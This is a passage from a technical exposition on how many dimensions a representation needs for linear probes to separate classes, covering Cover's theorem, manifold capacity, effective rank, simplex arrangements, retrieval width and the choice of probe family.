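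Max pooling keeps the largest number in each block, so its output depends on how the map lines up with the blocks. For example, a map with the values 1, 0, 0, 1 splits into the blocks (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a maximum of 1, so the pooled map averages 1. Shifting the map one position to the right, with wraparound, gives 1, 1, 0, 0. The maxima are now 1 and 0, so the pooled map averages 0.5. With average pooling, the pooled map averages 0.5 in both cases.

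After max pooling over 2 × 2 blocks, an object therefore has up to four different averages, one for each way the picture can line up with the blocks, and a probe must put all four on the same side. Farrell and colleagues prove that the share of separable labellings lies between the values that Cover's formula gives for a quarter of the filters and for all of them. With 64 filters, these bounds correspond to 16 and 64 usable dimensions. In their tests, max pooling lowered the share in both networks, and the share stayed within these bounds. If the tester cares only about shifts by whole blocks, max pooling does not lower the share.

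### Clouds that do not come from a group

Many useful equivalence classes are not orbits. Photographs of different mugs in different kitchens have no group that connects them, and cropping a photograph has no inverse. For such clouds, separable averages are still necessary, because the argument about average scores works for any cloud, but they are not sufficient. In the example of the square, the mug's average is (0, 0) and the key's is (0.5, 0). A line separates these two averages although no line separates the clouds. (The encoder in that example is not equivariant, since any matrix that rotates the mug's square also moves the key's point.)

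No exact count like Cover's exists for general clouds, but Chung and colleagues give an average-case theory. Suppose the tester randomly assigns one of two labels to each of K clouds in d dimensions, with K and d both large. As K/d grows, the chance that a linear probe can separate the two groups drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0. This drop occurs at a value of K/d called the manifold capacity, α ("manifold" is the term for a cloud in this literature). Its inverse, 1/α, is the number of dimensions needed per cloud. For single points, α is 2, which matches Cover's result of two points per dimension.

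Clouds need more room than points. The worst case is a cloud that fills an endless flat surface with m dimensions. A probe can keep such a surface on one side only if the score is constant along it, so w must be perpendicular to all m directions. If the surfaces have unrelated orientations, K of them use up Km dimensions and leave d − Km for separating K points, which takes K/2. Any cloud that lies within such a surface falls between the two extremes:

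1/2 ≤ 1/α ≤ m + 1/2

The number of classes a probe can handle thus grows in proportion to the width d, even when each class contains infinitely many points.

For a real cloud, m can be in the hundreds, so we learn little from the upper bound. Chung and colleagues get a better estimate from anchor points. The widest-margin boundary that separates a grouping has a weight vector that is a weighted sum of one point from each cloud's hull, called the cloud's anchor point. A cloud's anchor point moves when the labels or the other clouds change. The cloud's radius R is the typical distance of its anchor points from its centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. Its dimension D measures how many directions the anchor points spread over, and is never more than m.

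Across such a cloud, the score typically varies by about R√D, so separating the clouds is like separating their centres with a safety margin of that size. When R√D is large, the capacity is approximately

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes that, for small clouds, the capacity stays the same as long as R√D does. Halving the radius R therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the number of dimensions D.

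When each class is a single point, picking out a few classes from many takes far fewer dimensions than separating two random halves. Chung and colleagues find that this holds for clouds only if fR² is much smaller than 1, where f is the fraction of classes in the smaller group. If the clouds are large enough that fR² is much larger than 1, each class needs about as many dimensions as its cloud has, even when the smaller group is tiny.

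### Capacity in trained networks

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured these quantities in several image classifiers in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. For AlexNet, a 2012 classifier, they used 50 categories of photographs at a time. From the raw pixels to the last feature layer, the dimension of the clouds fell from above 80 to about 20, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Under the approximate formula, a class needs more than 50 dimensions at the pixels but only about eight at the last feature layer. Most of this gain comes from the drop in dimension. When they replaced the clouds with balls that had the measured dimension but kept the radius from the pixels, the balls reached 55% of the full capacity in the last layers.

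Training produced nearly all of this improvement, since the same network with random weights barely improved from layer to layer. Cohen and colleagues also made clouds by shifting and shearing single photographs, which is closer to the running example. For the strongest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

Their results on max pooling look more favourable than those of Farrell and colleagues. Pooling usually shrank the clouds' radius and dimension, although it also made their centres more correlated, which lowers capacity. The two findings are compatible because capacity is measured in classes per dimension and pooling discards dimensions, so a layer can gain capacity and still support fewer groupings in total.

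The original theory assumes that the clouds have random positions and orientations, and equivariant encoders violate this badly. In the encoder with 12 coordinates, each object's orbit lies in a plane, so m = 2. If 1,000 such planes had unrelated orientations, a probe could need up to 2,500 dimensions to solve half of the labellings. In an equivariant encoder, all the orbits share the same eight rotating coordinates, so a probe can ignore the same eight directions for every object, and 8 + 499 = 507 dimensions are enough.

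Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use a version of capacity that applies to a given set of clouds, correlated or not. They project the clouds onto n random directions, assign the clouds to groups at random, and find how large n must be for a linear probe to separate the groups. Capacity is the number of clouds divided by this critical n. The printed formula divides by the sum of the probabilities of success over all n, which would give more separable clouds a lower capacity. It should sum the probabilities of failure instead. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the method to linear regression, where the label is a number instead of a group.

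Because capacity uses random projections, it measures something different from a probe. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) describes capacity as an average case and a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin, as the best case, since the classifier can use every feature. A probe may find the one direction in thousands that separates two clouds, while most random projections lose that separation.

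Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) observed this gap in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, work through 256 nested true-or-false expressions step by step. For each step, they sorted the model's internal vectors into two clouds according to whether that step's answer was true or false, and computed the capacity of this grouping. The capacity peaked just before the model wrote the answer, then fell close to the level of random points. By Cover's count, 256 random points need about 128 dimensions, so that level is roughly 2/128, or 0.016. A linear probe could still recover the answer with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two steps.

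Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains the answer, and high capacity as a sign that the answer is ready for use. The timing fits this interpretation, and the pattern recurred in two other models and in a task about loan-style eligibility rules written in ordinary prose. But the researchers did not alter the vectors to see whether the model's answers changed. The fall in capacity shows that the answer took up a smaller part of the representation, but later layers might still read it from there, as the probe does.

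## Measuring usable dimensions in trained models

To support every grouping of K classes, a representation's class averages must span K − 1 dimensions. The encoder's width only sets an upper limit on the number they span. A tester can measure the actual number from stored representations before training any probe.

### Rank and singular values of the class averages

For the ten objects in four orientations, the check has three steps:

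1. Average the four representations of each object, which gives ten vectors of d numbers.
2. Subtract the mean of these ten vectors from each of them, and stack the results into a matrix with ten rows.
3. Compute the singular values of this matrix, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and count those above zero.

Each singular value measures how widely the averages spread along one of several perpendicular directions. After the mean is subtracted, at most nine singular values are nonzero, and the number of nonzero values is the affine dimension of the averages. This dimension must be nine for a linear probe to solve every grouping, and for an equivariant encoder nine is also enough.

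Because of rounding errors, a computer rarely returns an exact zero, so the tester has to decide how small is too small. In theory, a direction with a tiny singular value counts as much as any other. In practice, a probe that relies on it is fragile. The smallest weights that score one group's averages +1 and the other's −1 are

w = Σ (uₖ·y / sₖ) vₖ,

where y lists the ten labels as +1 or −1, vₖ is the direction belonging to sₖ, and uₖ lists the objects' relative positions along it. Dividing by a small sₖ gives large weights, which also magnify the differences between views of the same object. If those views scatter around their average with standard deviation σₖ along vₖ, their scores scatter around the target with a variance that, averaged over random labellings, equals

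Σ σₖ² / sₖ².

Suppose the scatter is 0.1 in every direction, eight singular values are 1 and the ninth is 0.05. The first eight directions together add 0.08 to the variance of the probe's scores, and the ninth adds 4. The standard deviation is then about 2, while the two targets are only 2 apart, so the probe is unreliable on individual views. For most purposes, the encoder has eight usable dimensions.

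Sampling can also inflate the count. If the views are a few photographs of different mugs instead of a complete set of rotations, each average contains some error in every direction. Averages that lie in four dimensions will then appear to fill nine. The tester can split the views in half, compute the averages for each half, and keep only the directions along which both halves arrange the objects the same way.

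### Effective rank and dimensional collapse

Researchers often summarise the singular values in one number, the effective rank. To compute it, divide each singular value by their sum, pₖ = sₖ / Σ sⱼ, and take

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

Nine equal singular values give an effective rank of 9. If the ninth shrinks to a hundredth of the others, the effective rank drops to 8.06. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) compares its own measure with RankMe, a 2023 method that ranks encoders by effective rank. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) instead uses the participation ratio, (Σ sₖ²)² / Σ sₖ⁴, where sₖ is the kth singular value.

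The two summaries can differ a lot, and neither can replace the full list of singular values. For the singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/9, the effective rank is 6.8, but the participation ratio is 2.2 because it squares the values, which gives the largest ones more influence. The ordinary rank is still 9, so a linear probe can separate all 511 groupings of the averages.

Effective rank also depends on which vectors go into the formula. RankMe uses the representations of individual inputs, so it counts directions that encode only orientation. The equivariant encoder with 12 coordinates could have an effective rank close to 12, even though only four of those coordinates do not change with orientation.

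In dimensional collapse, the representations occupy far fewer dimensions than the encoder's width allows. In the extreme case, the encoder outputs the same vector for every input. Methods that train an encoder to represent two views of a photograph alike are prone to collapse, since a constant output satisfies that aim perfectly. Dubois and colleagues point out that avoiding a constant is not enough, because an encoder with only two possible outputs would be almost as bad. They require that inputs from different classes never share an output.

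### Testing random groupings directly

The tester can also measure separability directly. In each trial, they flip a coin for each class to assign all its views to one of two groups, then use linear programming to check whether a flat boundary separates the groups. The result is the share of trials in which one does. Unlike the rank check, this test uses the individual views, so it also detects cases where the class averages are separable but the views are not.

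The share of separable groupings also gives an estimate of the usable dimensions. By Cover's count, half of the labellings of 2(d₀ + 1) points in general position in d₀ dimensions are separable. The tester can therefore add classes until half of the random groupings fail, then halve the number of classes and subtract one to estimate d₀. If half fail at 130 classes, the encoder has about 64 usable dimensions. With 60 usable dimensions, 24% of the groupings would be separable at 130 classes, and 100 trials are enough to tell that from 50%.

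Random groupings are much less informative when nearly all of them are separable. With ten classes in eight dimensions, 100 random draws miss the one grouping that cannot be separated 82% of the time. If 100 draws produce no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of groupings fail. For ten classes, it is easier to test all 511 groupings.

This limit affects an experiment that Dubois and colleagues ran to check their theorem. They treated the ten categories of CIFAR-10 as the equivalence classes, trained encoders of different widths, and recorded a linear probe's accuracy on the worst of ten random groupings. They report that perfect accuracy required nine dimensions with the ten classes, and 99 when they split the categories into 100 finer classes. Both numbers match K − 1, but ten random groupings are too few to locate the threshold. In eight dimensions,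 ten draws would include the one impossible grouping of ten classes only about 2% of the time. With 100 classes in general position, 65 dimensions would be enough to pass ten random groupings more than 99% of the time. If narrower encoders did fail, the cause was more likely a poor arrangement of the classes or imperfect training than too few dimensions.

### The simplex arrangement

The best arrangement of K classes would use all K − 1 dimensions equally. Dubois and colleagues derive such an arrangement from their ideal training loss. It is a regular simplex, in which every pair of points is the same distance apart.

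The classification loss falls when a representation's dot product with its own class's weights rises or its dot products with the other classes' weights fall. The proof assumes equally common classes, representations and weights of length 1, and at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes. Under these assumptions, the loss is lowest when all views of a class are at one point and the angles between classes are as large as possible.

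The average cosine between different classes is at least −1/(K − 1), which limits how large these angles can be. This is because the squared length of the sum of K unit vectors is K plus the sum of the cosines over all ordered pairs of different vectors, and it can't be negative. In a simplex, every pair has exactly this minimum cosine. For ten objects it is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. All nine nonzero singular values are equal, so the effective rank is 9.

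Some groupings are still harder than others. If a grouping puts k classes on one side and K − k on the other, the best boundary is at a distance of

½ √( K/(K − 1) × (1/k + 1/(K − k)) )

from every class. For ten objects this is 0.56 when one object stands against nine, and 0.33 when five stand against five. For 1,000 classes split in half it is only 0.03, so a small amount of scatter between views can spoil the grouping even in the ideal arrangement.

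The same researchers measured the average cosine in an encoder trained on TinyImageNet and found 0.81 between views of the same photograph and −0.002 between different photographs. The first average shows that the encoder is only partly invariant. They conclude that the arrangement is close to a simplex, but the second average is weak evidence for this, because any set of unit vectors that sums to zero has the same average cosine as a simplex with the same number of points. For example, ten objects evenly spaced on a circle average −1/9, as a ten-point simplex does, yet a linear probe fails on most of their groupings. Identifying a simplex requires checking that the individual cosines, or the singular values, are all equal.

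### What extra width added in the 2022 experiments

Dubois and colleagues widened the representations of ResNet18 and ResNet50, image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers, by adding filters, followed by ReLU, before the final average pooling. Adding a linear layer with 2,048 outputs to a 512-dimensional representation would not have helped, because its outputs would still lie on a 512-dimensional flat surface.

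The table gives linear-probe accuracy for ResNet18 on TinyImageNet after each of several successive changes to two training methods. The contrastive method trains the encoder to tell views of one photograph from views of others. In the distillation method, one part of the network predicts clusters that another part assigns.

| Change, added to those above | Contrastive | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
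| Best existing method | 44.9% | 43.5% |
| New training objective | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| 2,048 dimensions instead of 512 | 47.6% | 47.9% |
| 1,000 passes through the data instead of 300 | 48.7% | 49.2% |
| Stronger augmentations | 51.0% | 50.6% |

Width accounts for 1.8 of the 6.1 points gained by the contrastive method and 2.4 of the 7.1 gained by distillation. The extra layers may also have helped the wider encoders a little.

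On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the new distillation method scored 68.9% with a ResNet50, against 64.6% for an established method called SwAV. The methods differed in width as well as objective, since the new one used 8,192 dimensions and SwAV the usual 2,048. At 2,048 dimensions the new method scored 66.9%, so the objective contributed 2.3 points and the extra width 2.0. With longer training and extra crops of each photograph, the new method scored 74.0% against SwAV's 73.5%, but this lead depended on the extra width, since the new method scored only 73.0% at 2,048 dimensions.

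Width also explains part of the accuracy gain that people attribute to larger networks. On TinyImageNet, replacing a 512-dimensional ResNet18 with a 2,048-dimensional ResNet50 raised accuracy from 45.9% to 49.1%. Widening the ResNet18 to 2,048 dimensions achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 47.7%.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) compared 169 encoders and found that wider representations lowered a linear probe's error on its own training data, but raised the extra error on new photographs by almost as much. The improvement on the training data depended on the rank of the representations, so unused dimensions did not help. In one encoder, reading out 1,536 numbers instead of 384 raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.3% with all of ImageNet's labels, but lowered it from 57.9% to 49.6% with three labelled photographs per category.

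### Should every direction have the same variance?

A simplex is impossible when there are more than d + 1 classes. The closest equivalent is to spread the representations evenly over all d dimensions. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes a training method that aims for this. It pulls views of the same photograph together while pushing the representations as a whole towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with equal variance in every direction. *LeJEPA* argues that this distribution uniquely minimises prediction error across broad families of tasks. A linear probe tends to do worse on tasks that depend on directions with less variance than others, and someone training an encoder doesn't know which tasks will come up.

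Das and Chaudhari object that this argument holds only for the worst case over all tasks, whereas natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. Their experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, give this some support. LeJEPA's regulariser gave a linear-probe accuracy of 78.9%, and one that enforced the Gaussian more strictly gave 80.0%. Dropping the Gaussian's requirement that a representation's length be independent of its direction raised accuracy to 81.0%. However, the best version still pushed the directions to spread evenly over a sphere, so the result doesn't support letting dimensions collapse.

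They also show that LeJEPA's regulariser can miss a collapse. It projects a batch of representations onto random directions and compares each projection with a Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 representations to 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to look as Gaussian as possible to the regulariser. It accepted 90% of them. A random direction mixes all the coordinates, so it nearly always picks up some of the remaining variance. Across random directions, the variance of a batch collapsed from d to r dimensions itself varies by only

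2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)),

which is 0.03 here. The error from estimating a variance with 256 samples is 2/256, or about 0.008, and the optimisation hides much of the remaining difference. More random directions did not help, though larger batches did. A tester who wants to rule out collapse should compute the singular values instead of sampling directions. In LeJEPA's own encoders, the participation ratio stayed far below the width throughout training.

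### Intrinsic dimension measures something else

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set. A helix takes up three dimensions of space, but one number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any point on it.

Mordacq and colleagues estimate this quantity from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. Along a curve, adding more points barely changes the total length of the links. On a surface, the length grows with the square root of the number of points n. In m dimensions it grows as n^((m−1)/m), so the growth rate gives an estimate of m. The calculation uses no labels, and for one ResNet50 it took 2.1 minutes, compared with 64.5 minutes for training a linear probe.

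Across 33 image encoders, those with lower intrinsic dimension tended to have higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Higher effective rank also went with higher accuracy, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.49. The two results are compatible because an encoder can discard irrelevant differences between photographs, which lowers the intrinsic dimension, and still spread the remaining differences over many directions, where a linear probe can use them. When Mordacq and colleagues followed one encoder through training, its intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank rose.

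Intrinsic dimension therefore does not limit the number of groupings a linear probe can solve. Ten objects can lie along a single curve through nine-dimensional space and still be affinely independent, so that all 511 groupings are separable. A lower intrinsic dimension is also not always better, since a fully collapsed encoder has the lowest. *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods* (2022) similarly suggests that encoders trained without labels still need some complexity.

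The measure has a mixed record for choosing between training settings. For I-JEPA, a method that predicts the representations of hidden parts of an image, selecting by the measure gave an encoder with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% when selecting by effective rank. For another method, VICReg, effective rank led to the better encoder, with 69.1% accuracy compared with 65.5%.

### Width is rarely the limit in search

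Search engines are a good place to look for the effects of limited width because they pick small groups out of huge numbers of documents. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT test from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Each query asks who likes one particular thing, and the correct answer is always two people. The queries cover nearly all pairs of 46 people. Leading models with up to 4,096 dimensions found less than about 20% of the correct answers, even when they could return 100 documents. But when the researchers optimised the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 relevant documents.

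Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two possible causes. They froze the document vectors and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that ranks the relevant documents above all others. This is the same kind of test as the linear program for a grouping. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents, even with a small 768-dimensional encoder. Models that compute the query vector from the query's text rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, the documents were separable, but one of these models failed to learn where to put the boundary. It learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the answers to new ones, although it had seen all 46 documents in training.

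The high ceiling is only weak evidence that the document encoders are good. When a query has few relevant documents, even randomly placed document vectors in 768 dimensions would allow nearly all such queries.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, explain why small groups of documents need so few dimensions. If every set of k documents out of n must be retrievable and all vectors have length 1, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k) in any number of dimensions. A simplex achieves this margin for small groups but needs n − 1 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough for a margin of the same order. For groups of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises this number by only 60%. They also found that optimising the vectors with a different loss function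 from the one Weller and colleagues used succeeded with far fewer dimensions. The large widths in the earlier experiments were therefore probably due in part to the training method.

Width can still matter in narrow representations. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) reports a test on product search that kept only the first part of each vector. Results for easy queries stopped improving after 32 numbers, while the hardest tenth of queries needed 256.

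### When nobody knows the number of classes

So far the tester has known K because they chose the ten objects. For a general-purpose encoder, the equivalence classes cover every object it might see, so nobody can count them. The distillation method of Dubois and colleagues gives a rough sense of scale. It could sort TinyImageNet's training photographs into up to 16,384 clusters, and the entropy of its assignments suggests it used the equivalent of about 4,400. If those 4,400 clusters were equivalence classes, a 512-dimensional encoder could support fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ of their groupings.

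The choice of augmentations also changes K, since stronger augmentations create more of the chains that merge inputs into one class. A tester can't find all such chains in a finite set of photographs.

A test on a sample of classes is still informative, mainly when the probe fails. If a linear probe can't separate some grouping of 100 sampled classes, it also can't separate any grouping of the full set that splits those 100 in the same way. Passing on the sample doesn't show whether the probe can separate groupings that involve other classes. If the tester has good reason to believe that K exceeds d + 1, no test is needed, because some grouping must fail with any encoder. The tester can still estimate the usable dimensions from a sample, or list the groupings that users need and check each one, as Wikum and colleagues did with search queries.

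## Choosing how powerful the probe may be

When ten objects are evenly spaced on a circle, a linear probe cannot separate those at odd positions from those at even positions. A more powerful probe can. If x is the first of an object's two coordinates, and the first object sits at (1, 0), the score

16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x

is +1 for every second object and −1 for the objects in between. A tester who allows this score reports 100% accuracy, and one who allows only linear probes reports at most 60%, although the encoder is the same. Neither has made a mistake, so testers need a reason to prefer one probe family to another.

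### The case for simple probes

A powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose an "encoder" outputs the raw pixels unchanged. A deep network trained on those pixels can learn to recognise a mug in any orientation, because people build image classifiers this way. If the tester counts the deep network as a probe, the encoder passes the test without having done anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* quotes John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 warning that a high score may mean that the representation encodes the structure of interest, or that the probe has learned the task.

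In a test of invariance, the probe itself may supply the invariance. The equivariant encoder described earlier has 12 coordinates, made up of four fixed ones and four rotating pairs. A linear probe can use only the fixed ones, but a quadratic probe, whose score may also include squares and products of coordinates, can use the squared length u² + v² of each pair. In total, the quadratic probe has 30 usable dimensions: the four fixed coordinates, their ten squares and products, the four squared lengths, and 12 quantities that compare one rotating pair with another. That will normally be enough for all 511 groupings of ten objects. But the encoder still outputs different numbers for the upright mug and the sideways mug, and the probe removes the difference.

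A linear probe also tests what a single unit in a neural network's next layer could pick out from the representation, because each such unit usually starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for powerful probes but acknowledges that simple ones may show whether the information is structured in a way that makes it easy to use in later processing.

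### The case for powerful probes

The opposing argument is that a probe should estimate mutual information. For a label Y and a representation Z, this is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

Here the entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label, and H(Y | Z) is the number still needed by someone who knows the representation. Computing H(Y | Z) exactly requires the true probability of every label given every representation, which nobody has. A probe that assigns probability q(y | z) to each label gives an upper limit on it, because the probe's average loss, −log₂ q(y | z), satisfies

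average loss = H(Y | Z) + D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. It follows that

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − average loss.

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest one. On this view, deliberately using a weak probe needlessly underestimates the information. This is why *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the best available probe and rejects the distinction between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

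The circle shows how badly a weak probe can do. The odd-even label has an entropy of 1 bit, and the representation determines it completely, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. A probe built on the score above can push its loss as close to zero as the tester likes, which gives the right answer. The lowest loss for a linear probe is exactly 1 bit, which it reaches by ignoring the representation and giving both labels a probability of one half. The odd and even objects have the same average position, so no tilt of the boundary lowers the loss. The linear estimate of the information is therefore 0 bits. (A linear probe can still get six objects out of ten right, but its confident mistakes on the other four cost it more than it gains.)

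An encoder cannot add information about the label to its input (the data-processing inequality), so mutual information with the label does not increase even when the encoder makes a photograph easier to classify. With unrestricted probes, an encoder passes every invariant task as long as it never gives the same output to pictures from different classes. For 40 different photographs, a single weighted sum of the pixels with random weights almost certainly meets this condition. The same paper accepts this point and concludes that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

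Real probes are far from perfect, which weakens the case further. The paper's experiments compared BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word in its context, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT's representations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, because they determine which word it is. The researchers trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and kept the best. In six of eleven languages, they still estimated less information for BERT than for fastText. In Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, and the best one on fastText left 0.23. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes to limited data. So even with powerful probes, the estimates partly reflect how easy the information is to extract, and the researchers end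 the paper by calling for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

### Making the probe family part of the claim

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They keep the form of mutual information but let the tester name the family V of allowed probes. Write f[z](y) for the probability that probe f gives to label y after seeing z, and f[∅](y) for the probability it gives without seeing anything. Then

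H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](y) over probes f in V,

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) over probes f in V,

and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

("Lowest" includes values that probes can approach without reaching.) If V contains every possible probe, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only the linear probes, it measures how much a linear probe can reduce uncertainty about the label.

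The definition requires the family to include probes that ignore their input. If a probe in the family can give certain label probabilities for one input, some probe in the family must give those same probabilities for every input. A linear probe with a bias can do this by setting its weights to zero, so that only the bias determines the probabilities. Without a bias, zero weights make all labels equally likely, so the family fails the requirement if it can give any other probabilities. Xu and colleagues use this requirement to prove that usable information is never negative.

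Under linear probes, the circle has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of usable information about which object the picture shows, the maximum possible, and 0 bits about whether the object's position is odd or even. This combination is impossible with ordinary mutual information, because the object determines the position. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about the label but little usable information.

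Processing can also increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. In principle, the encrypted text and the public key determine the original message, so decryption doesn't change the total information. But a language classifier can use almost none of that information before decryption and a great deal afterwards. Similarly, an image encoder makes the information in pixels more usable to a linear probe by turning them into a representation. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more carefully. The inequality concerns total information, which an encoder doesn't increase by making existing information more usable.

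A tester has to estimate usable information from a finite sample, and this is harder for larger families. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N examples is off by at most

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N).

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how closely they can match random noise on N examples. Enlarging the family raises R, so a tester who allows more powerful probes needs more data for the same precision.

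Under this definition, the two camps are measuring different quantities, one with V unrestricted and the other with V small, and either number is meaningless without its V. The definition leaves open which family to choose.

### How much width a more powerful probe saves

The choice of probe family also changes how many dimensions an encoder needs. Dubois and colleagues extend their theorem from linear probes to other families. To support every grouping of K classes, an encoder needs enough dimensions for the family's VC dimension to reach K, because a family cannot shatter more points than its VC dimension. Linear probes on d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, so ten classes require nine dimensions.

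A quadratic probe is a linear probe on a longer list of numbers. In three dimensions, the list contains the three coordinates, their three squares and their three pairwise products, and the probe's score is a weighted sum of these nine numbers plus a bias. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) proves that a polynomial probe shatters a set of points exactly when a linear probe shatters the corresponding lists. The proof assumes coordinates of ±1, but the argument works for any coordinates. The tester can therefore apply the rank check from Burges's theorem to the longer lists.

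Counting the adjustable coefficients gives the VC dimension. *Some new maximum VC classes* (2013) recounts a theorem by the mathematician Richard Dudley: if the scores form a vector space of dimension n, the VC dimension is n. For polynomials of degree at most ℓ in d dimensions this is

C(d + ℓ, ℓ).

A full quadratic probe in three dimensions has C(5, 2) = 10 terms, so three dimensions can be enough for ten classes. In two dimensions it has only C(4, 2) = 6 terms.

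However, three dimensions are not always enough. Suppose the encoder scales every representation to length 1. The three squares then add up to 1, so at most eight of the nine numbers vary independently, and the probe must fail on at least one grouping of the ten objects. This can happen even when no four of the ten points lie in a plane.

For this reason, Dubois and colleagues use a second quantity for the sufficient width, the largest number N such that the family shatters every set of N points in general position. For quadratic probes, N = 2d + 1. To single out one of 2d + 1 points, we can divide the other 2d into two sets of d. Each set lies on a flat surface that misses the chosen point, and some linear score is zero exactly on that surface. The product of the two scores is zero at all the other points and nonzero at the chosen one. Adding one such product for each point, with suitable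 signs, gives any labelling.

This can fail with 2d + 2 points. If the points lie along the curve (t, t², …, tᵈ), a quadratic score becomes a polynomial of degree 2d in t, which changes sign at most 2d times. Labels that alternate along the curve require 2d + 1 changes. The same reasoning gives N = ℓd + 1 for degree ℓ.

The table gives the smallest width at which at least one arrangement of the classes works, and the smallest width at which every arrangement in general position works.

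| Probe family | 10 classes: some / every arrangement | 1,000 classes: some / every arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 9 / 9 | 999 / 999 |
| Quadratic | 3 / 5 | 44 / 500 |
| Cubic | 2 / 3 | 17 / 333 |
| Degree 5 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 200 |
| Degree 9 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 111 |
| Unrestricted | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The sufficient width is never smaller than the necessary one. For multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, small neural networks with one or more hidden layers), both widths depend on the number of layers and units. (The inequality for MLPs is reversed in the appendix by Dubois and colleagues, but the text just before it is correct.) An unrestricted probe needs only one dimension because it can look up the label for each of the K numbers separately.

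Points on a circle are among the hardest for polynomial probes. A polynomial of degree ℓ on a circle reduces to a constant plus a weighted sum of 2ℓ waves, so the ten objects behave like ten points in 2ℓ dimensions. By Cover's count, probes of degree 1, 2, 3 and 4 fail on 466, 256, 46 and 1 of the 511 groupings, respectively. Degree 4 fails only on the odd-even split, which requires degree 5.

Such circles also occur in trained networks. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists studies that found the months arranged in a circle inside two language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. A linear probe given only an evenly spaced circle of months could separate summer from the rest of the year. Picking out the months with 31 days would take a polynomial of degree 5, because that label changes ten times around the circle.

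### Which families survive a change of coordinates

Polynomials are only one way to make a probe more powerful. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) argue that polynomials are special because a representation's coordinates are partly arbitrary, and a probe's result should not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Suppose two networks give identical output scores for every input, and each computes its scores by multiplying its final representation by a matrix. Then Λz = Λ′z′. Assume that both matrices have rank d, the width of the representations, and that the first network's representations span all d dimensions. Since Λ′ has rank d, some matrix L undoes it, and z′ = LΛz. The same argument recovers z from z′, so the two representations differ only by an invertible matrix. If the output layers also have biases, the representations may also differ by a constant shift, because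 a change in the biases can cancel it. The two representations are then related by an affine change of coordinates, which is an invertible matrix followed by a shift.

The networks' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over the other. Lee and Kondor therefore require that if a probe family contains a score f(z), it also contains f(Gz + c) for every invertible matrix G and shift c. Otherwise, probes in the family might be able to read a property in one network but not in the other. Linear probes with a bias meet this requirement, but those without one do not, because a shift adds a constant to the score.

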